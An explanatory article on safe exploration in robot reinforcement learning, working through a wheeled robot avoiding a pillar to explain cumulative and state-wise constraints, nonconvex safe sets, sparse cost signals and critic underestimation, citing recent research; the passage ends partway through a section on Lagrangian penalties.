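# Safe exploration in robot reinforcement learning with nonconvex constraints and sparse cost signals

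## What counts as safe exploration for a robot?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. To find those actions, it has to try some whose outcomes it can't yet predict, which researchers call exploration. A bad action in a video game does no harm, but a robot arm can hit the table or the person beside it. Safe exploration is the problem of learning this way without causing harm during training.

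*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the problem, gave the example of a robot helicopter that may run into the ground or damage property while exploring. An engineer can guard against one known hazard with an override, such as a command to climb whenever the helicopter gets too low. *Concrete Problems* argued that engineers probably can't write an override for every possible failure, and that a more principled approach is needed.

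Most robots avoid the issue because engineers train the controller in a simulator, then freeze it and install it. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) describe this as the usual practice for humanoid robots. They say its weakness is that the robot's surroundings, tasks and body keep changing for years after the learning has stopped.

Simulations can also be misleading. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a small four-legged robot and a simulation of it, then ran ten walking controllers from the simulation on the real robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but the best one in simulation ranked sixth on the real robot. In earlier experiments, the learning algorithm had learned to jitter the feet in a way that moved the simulated robot forward but not the real one. Learning directly on the robot avoids both problems, but the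 errors then happen on a physical machine.

### A robot, a pillar and two kinds of constraint

For example, suppose a wheeled robot starts at (−2, 0) on a flat floor, with distances in metres, and its goal is at (2, 0). A round pillar of radius 0.5 m stands at the origin. The robot has no camera and no map. Its only safety signal is a bumper that reads 1 on contact and 0 otherwise.

The *state* $s$ describes the robot's situation at one moment, here its position $(x, y)$. (A faster robot's state would also need its speed and heading.) An *action* $a$ is a command to the wheels. The *reward* $r$ is the score for each step. A simple choice is −1 per step until the robot reaches the goal, so that quick routes score best. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that picks an action in each state, often with some randomness. An *episode* is one run, from the start until the robot arrives or time runs out,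 after which a person or a machine returns it to the start. Training produces a sequence of policies, each revised from the one before. If the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance, the setup is a Markov decision process.

Nothing in it mentions safety yet. The most common way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Alongside the reward, each step now has a *cost* $c$, a separate number that records how unsafe the step was, and the policy has to keep the expected total cost of an episode within a *cost budget* $d$:

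$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over many episodes run with policy $\pi$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count slightly less. This is a cumulative constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that it is appealing partly because it is convenient. Cost adds up in the same way as reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into a single signal, reward minus a weighted cost, and still use standard reinforcement learning methods.

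The alternative is a state-wise constraint, which has to hold at every time step. It needs a *margin function* $h(s)$, a number that is zero or positive exactly when the state is allowed:

$$h(s_t) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } t$$

If we treat the robot as a point, the margin for the pillar is $h(s) = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2} - 0.5$, the distance to the pillar's surface. It is 1.5 at the start, 0 at the surface and negative inside. The bumper closes when the robot presses in, that is, when $h(s) < 0$, and each such step is a *violation*. An engineer with a tape measure could write this function down. The robot cannot read it, because all it has is the bumper. (Many papers flip the sign and require the constraint function to be zero or negative, which changes nothing of substance.)

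The two constraints can disagree about the same behaviour. Take episodes of eight steps, a policy with no randomness, $\gamma = 1$ and a budget of $d = 1$, and let the cost be the bumper reading. A robot that clips the pillar once produces these costs:

0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0

The total is 1, so the policy meets the cumulative constraint. It breaks the state-wise one at the fourth step.

Now lend the robot a range sensor, and let the cost rise as it nears the pillar, reaching 1 only on contact. A robot that squeezes past without touching might produce:

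0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0

This time the total is 1.4, which is over budget, even though $h(s)$ never fell below zero. With the bumper alone, this second mismatch cannot occur, because a robot that never touches the pillar has a total cost of zero, which is within any budget. So for the robot as described, the state-wise constraint is the stricter of the two.

A limit on average cost can also allow prolonged contact in some episodes. A policy that avoids the pillar in nine episodes out of ten but scrapes along it for five steps in the tenth has an expected cost of 0.5, half the budget. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) distinguishes state-wise constraints, which apply to each run, from CMDP constraints, which apply only to the expectation.

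If the cost is never negative, setting the budget to zero makes the two constraints coincide, because the total can average zero only when practically every run has zero cost. But many methods need some slack. For example, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, assume in their proofs that the best permitted policy stays strictly below the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero.

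The chance constraint, a middle position, limits the probability that an episode contains any violation. Wachi and colleagues relate it to the cumulative constraint using the fact that the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.01 expected violations per episode therefore guarantees that each episode has at most a 1% chance of containing a violation. Whether that is good enough depends on how many episodes the training takes.

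### Three promises under one name

"Safe" can describe the final policy, every policy used during training, or every step the robot took. Papers use similar language for all three. Suppose the wheeled robot trains for 1,000 episodes and revises its policy after each one.

The weakest guarantee covers only the final policy. The robot may hit the pillar in any of the 999 earlier episodes, as long as its final policy satisfies the constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) says that the usual CMDP methods offer only this guarantee. They converge to a safe policy but often violate the constraint during training, so the paper considers them unsuitable for learning directly on real robots. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) calls this guarantee safety after convergence and notes that the final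 policy can also be held to the state-wise standard, which is stricter but still allows the same violations during training.

A stronger guarantee covers every policy the robot tries. Wendl and colleagues require the expected cost to be at most $d$ in every training episode, but they tolerate poor reward during training. This rules out a reckless early phase but still allows each policy some expected cost. If $d$ is 0.01 collisions per episode, every policy can comply while the robot has up to ten collisions on average over 1,000 training episodes.

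The strictest definition of safe exploration requires $h(s_t) \ge 0$ at every step of every episode, under every policy. Liu and colleagues use this definition, as do Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. Yang and colleagues also don't allow the robot to avoid a violation by ending the episode just before it happens. For example, a car speeding toward a wall must still have a way to stay safe from then on.

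When the robot's knowledge is statistical, a safety guarantee usually holds only with a stated probability. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, prove that their algorithm never enters an unsafe state with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where the user chooses $\delta$. This probability covers the whole run, however long, so the guarantee is much stronger than one that gives the same probability for each episode. The proof applies to a finite set of states, such as the cells of a map. It assumes that the robot starts in states known to be safe, knows where each action leads, and knows a limit on how sharply safety can change from one place to the next.

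Researchers disagree about which of these standards to adopt. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. Wendl and colleagues use the CMDP because it is flexible and can express several other notions of safety. Murali and colleagues object that most CMDP work gives guarantees only after convergence or in expectation, and that neither is enough when a single violation can do damage.

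What counts as safe exploration seems to depend largely on the kind of harm. A budget suits harm that accumulates, such as heat in a motor or wear on a gear, because a little less tomorrow can offset a little more today. It suits collisions badly, because earlier episodes without a collision don't make up for a broken wrist.

### What an unsafe training run costs

In simulation, the weakest safety guarantee is often enough. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that violations are not a problem in simulation, but in the real world they may damage the robot or its surroundings, or harm people.

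Random exploration can damage even a robot designed to survive it. Lupu and colleagues built the Open Ant with motors that are large for its size and joints that cannot make the legs collide with each other. Its parts cost about 2,200 US dollars, and most of its body is 3D-printed. The robot learned to walk in about an hour, without a simulator, using two quite different learning algorithms. A leg broke during one experiment and took ten minutes to repair. For one of the algorithms, the team shortened the opening phase of purely random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000, or about four minutes, partly because such actions could damage the robot. Lupu and colleagues expect that more complex robots could need substantially more effort to protect.

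Robots also wear down gradually as they train. The Ant's feet developed holes until the team fitted them with rubbery printed socks, and dust from the wooden floor changed the grip. In a stress test that used a heavy load to stall the joints, a knee motor on the cheaper version of the robot reached its 72 °C limit and shut down after about half an hour. Wear also makes safety harder to prove, because by the end of training the robot differs slightly from the one that produced the early data.

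A simulator resets itself at once, but a real robot that has tipped over or dropped its object may need a person to reset it. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measured the time lost to failures on a cheap robot arm that moved a cube into a tray and back out again, so that each successful task reset the other. In their first ten-minute session, failed attempts took 242 of the 434 seconds of policy execution. In later sessions totaling 51 minutes, failures took 27% of execution time under a simple scheduling rule and 36% under a rule that called for help after two failures in a row, a difference that was not statistically significant. The policies were frozen, so these figures describe repeated practice, not learning. A policy still early in learning would presumably waste more time.

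A human supervisor can prevent many failures, and plenty of real-robot experiments rely on one. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) calls this a human bottleneck because supervisors get tired, react late and cost money, which limits how long training can run and on how many robots. Better algorithms may reduce the need for supervision, but they have not removed it. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method that reduces falls during training, though so far only in simulation, and states that the method replaces neither human supervision nor emergency stops.

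The strongest reason to consider safety at each step is that a robot can injure people nearby. Ray and colleagues write that robots that interact with humans should never injure them while exploring. This standard rules out any cost budget that allows some injuries. It also applies throughout training, so a safe final policy is not enough.

### What the robot has to know beforehand

Stricter safety guarantees require more prior knowledge. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that methods for making the trained robot safe at every step often need very little prior knowledge, whereas methods for keeping the training itself safe typically assume known or stable dynamics, or a controller that is already safe. Yang and colleagues explain that some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid because a robot with no model of its environment has to violate the safety constraints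 to learn which moves are unsafe.

The wheeled robot is in this position. Without more information, it can find out about the pillar only by driving into it, and two features of the problem make matters worse. The safe set, meaning all the states that the constraint allows, is *nonconvex* because the start and the goal are both allowed but the straight line between them runs through a metre of pillar. The robot therefore has to go round one side or the other. The cost is also *sparse*. The bumper reads 0 at 1.5 m and still reads 0 at a millimetre, so the robot gets no warning before it hits the pillar.

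## How do nonconvex constraints make exploration harder?

A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. An empty rectangular floor is convex, but adding the pillar makes the remaining floor nonconvex. The points (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8) lie on opposite sides of the pillar, and both are safe, with a margin of $h = 0.3$. Their average is (0, 0), the pillar's centre, where $h = -0.5$. Any obstacle in the middle of the floor makes the safe area nonconvex, even if the obstacle has a simple shape. Papers that test "nonconvex obstacles" usually mean obstacles that are themselves hollow, L-shaped or built from several parts.

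A set is *star-convex* if it has at least one point from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. Someone standing there could see the whole set. Two crossing corridors are star-convex because a person at the crossing sees both, but they aren't convex. The floor around the pillar isn't star-convex, because the pillar always hides the floor behind it. A *disconnected* safe set consists of separate pieces with no safe path between them. The pillar leaves the floor connected because the robot can drive round it, but a wall across the whole room would cut the floor in two.

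These definitions apply to more than positions on a floor, and papers don't always specify the space. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about actions. A car at a junction can safely wait for an oncoming car or accelerate hard and merge ahead of it, but moderate acceleration causes a crash, so the safe actions form two separate pieces. Other papers apply the definitions to the policy's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, such as a neural network's weights. Averaging the parameters of two safe policies can produce an unsafe one.

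A problem can be nonconvex in one of these spaces and convex in another. When the wheeled robot starts, 1.5 m from the pillar, it can safely steer in any direction for the next tenth of a second, so its safe actions form a convex set even though its safe positions on the floor do not. If it is moving fast and has almost reached the pillar, it can avoid a collision only by steering hard left or hard right, so its safe actions are nonconvex too.

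### Averaging left and right

Many reinforcement learning algorithms for robots use a Gaussian policy, which outputs one average action and adds bell-shaped random noise. Suppose the wheeled robot chooses only the value of $y$ at which it passes the pillar, once per episode. Values of 0.8 and −0.8 are equally good, and anything between −0.5 and 0.5 is a collision. The Gaussian that best fits an even split between the two good values has a mean of 0, which is the pillar's centre, and a standard deviation of 0.8. It hits the pillar in about 47% of episodes. A Gaussian with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 hits it in about 0.1%. A Gaussian policy can therefore be safe here, but only if it keeps to one side of the pillar.

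Combining two safe policies can produce an unsafe one. If one policy steers left around a pillar and the other steers right by the same amount, averaging their actions drives the robot straight into it. Choosing a policy by coin toss at the start of each episode and following it to the end is as safe as the policies themselves, but tossing the coin again at every step is less safe because the left and right commands largely cancel out.

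*Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this kind of averaging in a simulation with goals in opposite directions. The Gaussian policy barely moved because the pulls towards the different goals cancelled. A diffusion policy produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, and it can favour several distinct actions at once. In the same simulation, the diffusion policy travelled to different goals.

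Richer policies don't always keep both options, though. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) trained diffusion policies to copy demonstrations of turning a T-shaped object, with clockwise and anticlockwise examples equally common in every training batch. In all ten training runs, the policy turned the object almost entirely one way. A robot that learned to pass a pillar almost entirely on one side would be safe as long as that side stayed open.

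The averaging argument also applies only to a single decision. Over many steps, a Gaussian policy can split between two routes, because a small random deviation early on can lead to states where the average action steers further in the same direction. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) constructed an example in which 128 runs from the same starting point split between the two sides of an obstacle.

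A stricter limit applies to deterministic policies whose action changes continuously with the state, as a standard neural network's output does. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a policy sometimes cannot be safe from every starting point. If a ring of robots around the pillar all follow the same continuous policy towards one goal, neighbouring robots stay close together, so the robots always form a closed loop. The whole loop has to end up inside the goal region, but it can't get there without passing through the pillar, so at least one robot must hit the pillar.

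If the starting points don't surround the obstacle, a continuous policy may be able to stay safe by always passing on the same side, though this makes the route longer from some of them. The dangerous starting points can also be very rare. In simulation, Zou and colleagues had to compare starts one centimetre apart to expose the problem, and they suggest that this is why earlier tests with random starts missed it.

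They also ran a wheeled robot at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle. With a continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started in the centre. Their alternative policy outputs several weighted Gaussians and uses the mean of the one with the largest weight, so its action can jump from left to right. With that policy, the robot also avoided the obstacle when it started in the centre. This hardware test shows how trained policies behave but doesn't provide evidence about safety during training.

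### When the shape does no harm

In one important case, the shape of the forbidden region makes no difference to the planning method. The problem must have a finite number of states and actions, the planner must know where each action leads and what it costs, and the constraint must be cumulative. The planner can then work with visit frequencies instead of actions. Let $q(s,a)$ be the expected number of times per episode that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$. The constrained problem becomes

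$$\max_{q \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d$$

$$\sum_a q(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,q(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the probability that an episode starts in $s$, and $P(s \mid s',a')$ is the probability that action $a'$ in state $s'$ leads to $s$. The second line requires visits to a state to equal the episodes that start there plus the arrivals from other states.

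Every expression is linear in $q$, so this is a linear programme, and standard algorithms can find its global optimum. The planner then recovers the policy as $\pi(a \mid s) = q(s,a) / \sum_{a'} q(s,a')$. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that the same problem is nonconvex when written in terms of policies, whereas the possible visit frequencies form a convex set.

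This programme represents the pillar only in its list of costs, which has a 1 for each cell inside the pillar and a 0 for every other cell. With a budget of zero, the programme rules out the pillar's cells. A maze could be represented in the same way. If we average the visit frequencies of the left-hand and right-hand routes, we get half as many visits to each side and none to the pillar. Tossing a coin once per episode to choose the route gives the same frequencies.

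The method works only when the problem is small enough to compute and the costs are known. A floor 6 m square has 3,600 cells of 10 cm, and with eight possible moves per cell the programme has 28,800 unknowns, which a computer can handle easily. A robot arm with six joints and 100 positions per joint has a trillion configurations, even without counting speeds. The robot with the bumper also lacks the list of costs. Robot learning methods therefore usually improve a policy or a path in small steps, and the shape of the constraints does matter for these methods.

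### Getting stuck on one side

Suppose the robot has learned to pass the pillar at $y = 0.8$, and someone moves the goal to (2, −1), which makes the other side shorter. A typical algorithm shifts the policy's average action slightly after each batch of data. Going from 0.8 to −0.8 in small shifts takes the average through the pillar, where almost every episode ends in a collision. An algorithm that keeps every policy within a tight cost budget will therefore stay on the longer route.

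The robot could switch sides safely by taking the new side in 10% of episodes, then 20%, and so on, without ever aiming at the pillar. But a policy with a single Gaussian for that decision can't represent such a mixture, so part of the difficulty comes from the policy's design. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a small problem, with no safety constraint, where a Gaussian policy that starts centred on zero stays there while its noise shrinks, so it explores less and less.

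Trajectory optimisation, which plans a whole path by repeatedly adjusting it, has a similar weakness. The planner can't gradually move a path from one side of the pillar to the other without pushing it through the pillar. It usually returns the best path near its first guess, which may be on the wrong side.

Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, measured the effect of committing to one side in simulated parking. They used a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes it if it would lead to a violation. The learned policy proposed four manoeuvres, one for each of four parking spaces, and in 50 of the scenarios a wall blocked the side that the policy initially preferred. In those scenarios, a filter that followed only the preferred manoeuvre avoided collisions but never reached a parking space, because the car stopped near the wall.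 A filter that considered all four manoeuvres together also avoided collisions, and it succeeded in 48 scenarios when it planned one second ahead and in all 50 when it planned two seconds ahead. This filter still found only locally best paths, and with the wall removed it failed once in 50 scenarios because the car stalled near an obstacle.

Nonconvexity also slows a robot that starts in a small region it knows to be safe and gradually expands that region. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) requires the robot to have a safe path to each new measurement point and from there back to a safe set. If two points are 20 cm apart on opposite sides of a thin wall, at the middle of its 4 m length, the robot has to establish that a path of about 4 m around the wall is safe to get from one to the other.

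Roknilamouki and colleagues analyse the corresponding problem for actions. Their algorithm is given one safe action in every state and has to learn how far it can safely depart from that action. It can always try a small part of a desired change if the available actions are star-convex around the known one, but if they have a gap, as at the junction, a partial change may land in it.

The gap also makes the estimates unstable. Suppose the available actions are the numbers from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, larger actions earn more reward, and the algorithm estimates an upper limit on what is safe. If the estimated limit falls from just above 2/3 to just below it, the best permitted action drops to 1/3. Jumps like this break the usual statistical argument that the learned values are accurate. To prevent this, the robot starts by trying only small changes to the known safe action until its estimate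 of the limit settles.

With this phase, Roknilamouki and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm never violates the constraint. The reward it loses compared with the best safe policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. They assume that rewards, costs and transitions are all linear in features that the designer supplies, and that the available actions have no gaps close to the known safe action or the safety limit. In a simulated merging task, the algorithm never violated its lane-keeping constraint, but a separate, pretrained module had already removed the actions that would cause collisions.

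### Replacing a curve with a straight line

Many methods linearise a constraint, replacing its curved boundary with a straight one that matches it near the current state. At (0, 0.8), the pillar's margin function is approximately $0.3 + (y - 0.8)$, which is zero or more when $y \ge 0.5$. Requiring $y \ge 0.5$ is safe, but it rules out more than half of the floor, including the start and the original goal. The error is always on the cautious side for a round pillar, but on the inside of a curved wall the straight line allows points beyond the wall.

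*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) used linearisation in a safety layer, an early kind of safety filter. The layer predicts a safety signal as a linear function of the action, then makes the smallest change to the action that brings the prediction within the limit. The layer was trained beforehand on separate data, and once it was in place, the robot never violated the constraints in the paper's simulated tasks.

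In *Safe Online Exploration with Nonlinear Constraints* (2021), Quint, Howell and colleagues tested whether a linear layer was good enough when it had to learn during the task. They used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot reaches goals or presses buttons while avoiding hazards. Their alternative layer uses a neural network to predict the cost of each action. The network is made of linear pieces, so the layer can divide the possible actions into regions, discard those whose predicted cost is too high and sample from the rest of the policy's Gaussian. In the pillar example, it would cut out the middle of the bell curve and leave both sides. The number of regions can double with each additional neuron, so the team limited the search to 200 milliseconds per action, after which the layer returned the least unsafe action it had found.

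They first compared the two models' predictions on data from a policy trained without safety constraints:

| Simulated robot | Unsafe cases detected, linear | Unsafe cases detected, nonlinear | Safe cases recognised, linear | Safe cases recognised, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 73.7% | 75.9% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| Car | 68.9% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 78.5% |
| Doggo (four legs) | 73.8% | 79.8% | 71.6% | 75.0% |

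The nonlinear model did better throughout, but it still missed between a fifth and a third of the unsafe cases. The team then trained the Point robot with each layer. With the linear layer, the policy tended to become overcautious partway through training, sometimes so much that it did nothing useful. With the nonlinear layer, the robot earned about as much reward as an unconstrained one in two of the three tasks and reduced the rate of cost by about 10% or more. Its performance also began to collapse in the third task but then recovered.

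This is only weak evidence about nonconvexity. The cost in Safety Gym is either 0 or 1 at each step, and a linear function fits a jump badly whatever the shape of the hazard. A 10% reduction also leaves most of the violations.

### Breaking the route into subgoals

An intermediate goal can split a detour into easier parts. If the wheeled robot first drives to (0, 0.8) and then to (2, 0), both parts are straight lines that clear the pillar by about 24 cm. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2024) presents a learning method based on this idea and tests it in simulation.

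The method trains two policies together. The first proposes a subgoal, a state that splits the trip in two and is chosen to make the longer part as short as possible. A penalty keeps the subgoals similar to states the robot has already visited. The second policy drives the robot. Its training rewards progress, penalises cost and encourages it to act as it would if it were heading for the subgoal. After training, the robot uses only the second policy.

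The main comparison was with SAC-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that adds a cost penalty and raises its weight whenever the policy exceeds the cost budget. In one set of tests, a simulated car drove through narrow corridors on a 40 m square map. Each step within 30 cm of an obstacle added 1 to the cost, and the budget was 3. On easy routes, with at most one turn, the subgoal method succeeded in 92% of trials and collided in 1%, compared with 81% and 4.1% for SAC-Lagrangian. On routes with two turns, the subgoal method succeeded in 84% of trials and collided in 2%, while SAC-Lagrangian neither reached the goal nor collided in any trial.

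Angulo and colleagues mainly blame the safety constraint for discouraging exploration. But the same algorithm without a constraint also scored 0% on the harder routes, so the length of the detour must explain at least part of the failure. A separate test in Safety Gym better distinguishes the effect of the constraint from that of the distance. For the Point robot, adding subgoals to SAC-Lagrangian raised success from 53.6% to 92.5%. Removing the safety constraint from the subgoal method increased collisions from 2.5% to 11.1%.

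These rates describe the trained policies, and the method gives no guarantees about collisions during training. Its subgoal policy outputs a distribution with a single peak, so it could in principle average two good subgoals and place a subgoal at the pillar's centre. The penalty for unfamiliar states should make that less likely. A conventional planner with a complete map solved every corridor task without a collision, but it took an average of 51 seconds to plan the harder routes.

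### Tests that change the obstacle

Few experiments vary the obstacle while keeping the learning method the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does this in a simulated navigation task with four layouts. The first has a single obstacle in an easy position, the second has a single obstacle in a harder position, and the other two have nonconvex combinations of constraints. At the end of training, a policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which penalizes cost, was safe with probability 1.00 in the first layout, 0.00 in the second, and 0.15 and 0.00 in the nonconvex ones. Moving a single obstacle was enough to make the policy unsafe, so position seems to matter at least as much as shape.

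Goodall and Belardinelli's own method switches to a prepared fallback controller whenever it can't confirm, using a learned model, that the robot could recover. By the end of training, it was safe with probability 1.00 in all four layouts, although in other tasks it sometimes violated constraints early on, before its model became accurate. Its reward was lower in the two nonconvex layouts (4.7 and 15.5) than in the first two (32.2 and 22.9).

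In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) found a similar trade-off with a simulated surgical tool that had to leave its planned path to avoid an obstacle. A policy trained with penalties for contact had no collisions with a sphere, but it overlapped a hollow, perforated cone in 1.75% of steps. A second method, which trained on the safety margin separately from the reward, had no collisions with either shape, but it stayed within 1 cm of the planned path in only 36% of steps with the cone, compared with 80% with the sphere. The cone results come from only three training runs, none of which quite reached the goal. The cone also put two walls across the path, so its shape was not the only thing that made the task harder.

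Awkward shapes are easier to handle when the robot knows them in advance. *Iterative Convex Optimization with Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance among Polytopes* (2026) guided simulated robots, including an L-shaped one, through tight mazes by solving a series of convex problems. *Learning Safety for Obstacle Avoidance via Control Barrier Functions* (2025) learned a function that predicts the clearance between robot and obstacle, and used it to steer convex and nonconvex robots through narrow passages in simulation. This method was given points along the obstacles' outlines, which the wheeled robot doesn't have.

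## Why does a sparse cost signal teach so little?

Suppose the wheeled robot has driven 50 episodes without touching the pillar. Its bumper has produced thousands of readings, all 0. Many algorithms use such readings to train a *cost critic*, a learned function that predicts the future cost of taking an action in a given state. A critic that predicts 0 everywhere, even inside the pillar, fits these readings perfectly, but so does one that predicts 0 along the routes already driven and 1 everywhere else. Ordinary training gives no reason to prefer the second, more cautious critic.

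Near misses don't help either, because the bumper reads 0 for them. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that in simulated navigation tasks where the cost is 1 only if the robot touches a hazard, most training updates contain little information about trajectories that were almost unsafe. The signal is even sparser when a person gives each recorded episode a single label, safe or unsafe, as in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026). That paper's method spreads each label over the episode's individual steps.

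### Safer robots see fewer failures

The robot learns where the pillar is by hitting it, so the fewer violations it commits, the less it learns about where they occur. In the extreme case, a safety filter overrides every unsafe action. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learn With Imagination* that this also prevents the policy from learning to avoid danger by itself. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) accept that robots learning without a model of their surroundings will commit some violations, and try only to reduce the number.

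Rare failures also take a long time to show up. If a policy fails on average once in 1,000 episodes, the probability that 100 episodes pass without any failure is

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$$

or about 90%. Even 1,000 episodes pass without a failure 37% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the robot needs about 3,000 episodes, which take 50 hours at a minute each. If training then makes the policy ten times safer, the robot needs about 30,000 episodes, or three weeks of continuous driving.

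Training also has to distinguish better policies from worse ones. Suppose one policy fails once in 1,000 episodes and another fails twice as often. If the robot runs each for 100 episodes, there is a 74% chance that neither fails, in which case the data don't show which is safer.

Letting the robot continue after a collision produces more collisions per episode, but they remain a tiny part of the data. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) allowed a navigating robot up to 50 collisions before each reset. With a filter that skipped repeated contacts in nearly the same pose, collisions still made up less than 1% of the stored experience. A model that always predicted "no collision" would be right more than 99% of the time on this data.

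### The label arrives after the mistake

By the time the bumper reads 1, the robot has already made its mistake. If it drove straight at the pillar for 1.5 m, any of several earlier commands might have caused the collision. A slow, agile robot could have turned away at the last moment, while a fast one had to start braking much earlier. Working out which action caused a later outcome is called the *credit assignment* problem.

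One remedy is to practise the moments before a collision. *SEA-Nav* (2026), a method for training four-legged robots to navigate, returns the robot to its state about two seconds before a collision so that it can try again. This is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot can't jump back to an earlier position and speed.

More commonly, the cost critic carries the information back. Suppose the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives cost $c$, arrives in state $s'$ and takes action $a'$ there. The standard update is

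$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\big(c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\big)$$

Here $Q_c$ is the critic's prediction, $\alpha$ is a step size between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The new prediction mixes the old one with the cost just received plus the discounted prediction for the next step.

Suppose the robot drives at the pillar in steps of 30 cm, and the bumper closes on the sixth step. The critic starts at 0 everywhere, and the algorithm updates each prediction once per drive, in the order of driving. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, repeating the same drive gives these predictions for driving forward at each distance from the pillar:

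| After drive | 1.5 m | 1.2 m | 0.9 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

The predicted cost spreads back one step per drive, so the robot collides six times before the critic predicts any cost at the starting point. Practical algorithms store each step and train on it repeatedly, which lets the predicted cost spread back without further collisions. It still spreads only through actions that the robot has tried.

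Discounting also weakens the cost signal in states long before a collision. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps per second, a collision ten seconds ahead counts for only 0.37 of its full cost. The expected cost is even smaller when a collision is unlikely. If one drive in 50 from some state ends in a collision with a cost of 1, the correct prediction there is at most 0.02, which a neural network can easily fail to distinguish from 0.

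Critics also tend to underestimate cost, which is the more dangerous error. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the policy choosing actions with low predicted cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.2, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The lower of the two estimates then averages 0.15. When Gao and colleagues compared the critics of two standard algorithms with the actual average cost over 1,000 episodes, the critics' predictions were consistently too low. Their explanation applies to any noisy critic, so sparse costs are not the only cause.

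Sparse costs seem to make the problem worse. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) tested an exploration rule designed to keep the cost incurred during training within a budget. The rule worked well in simulated running tasks, where every step above a speed limit cost 1. It made almost no difference in navigation tasks with scattered hazards, where the critic underestimated the cost early in training and the robots exceeded the budget. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, more than the exploration rule, is the major bottleneck when costs are sparse.

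The speed cost is also either 0 or 1, so a binary signal isn't enough to cause the problem. How soon and how often the 1s arrive probably matters more. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the navigation hazards were far apart, so reward and cost seldom conflicted and the rule had little effect.

### A penalty that rises only after violations

Lagrangian methods train the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, where the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the measured average cost $\hat J_c$ with the budget $d$ and updates the multiplier with step size $\eta$:

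$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big)$$

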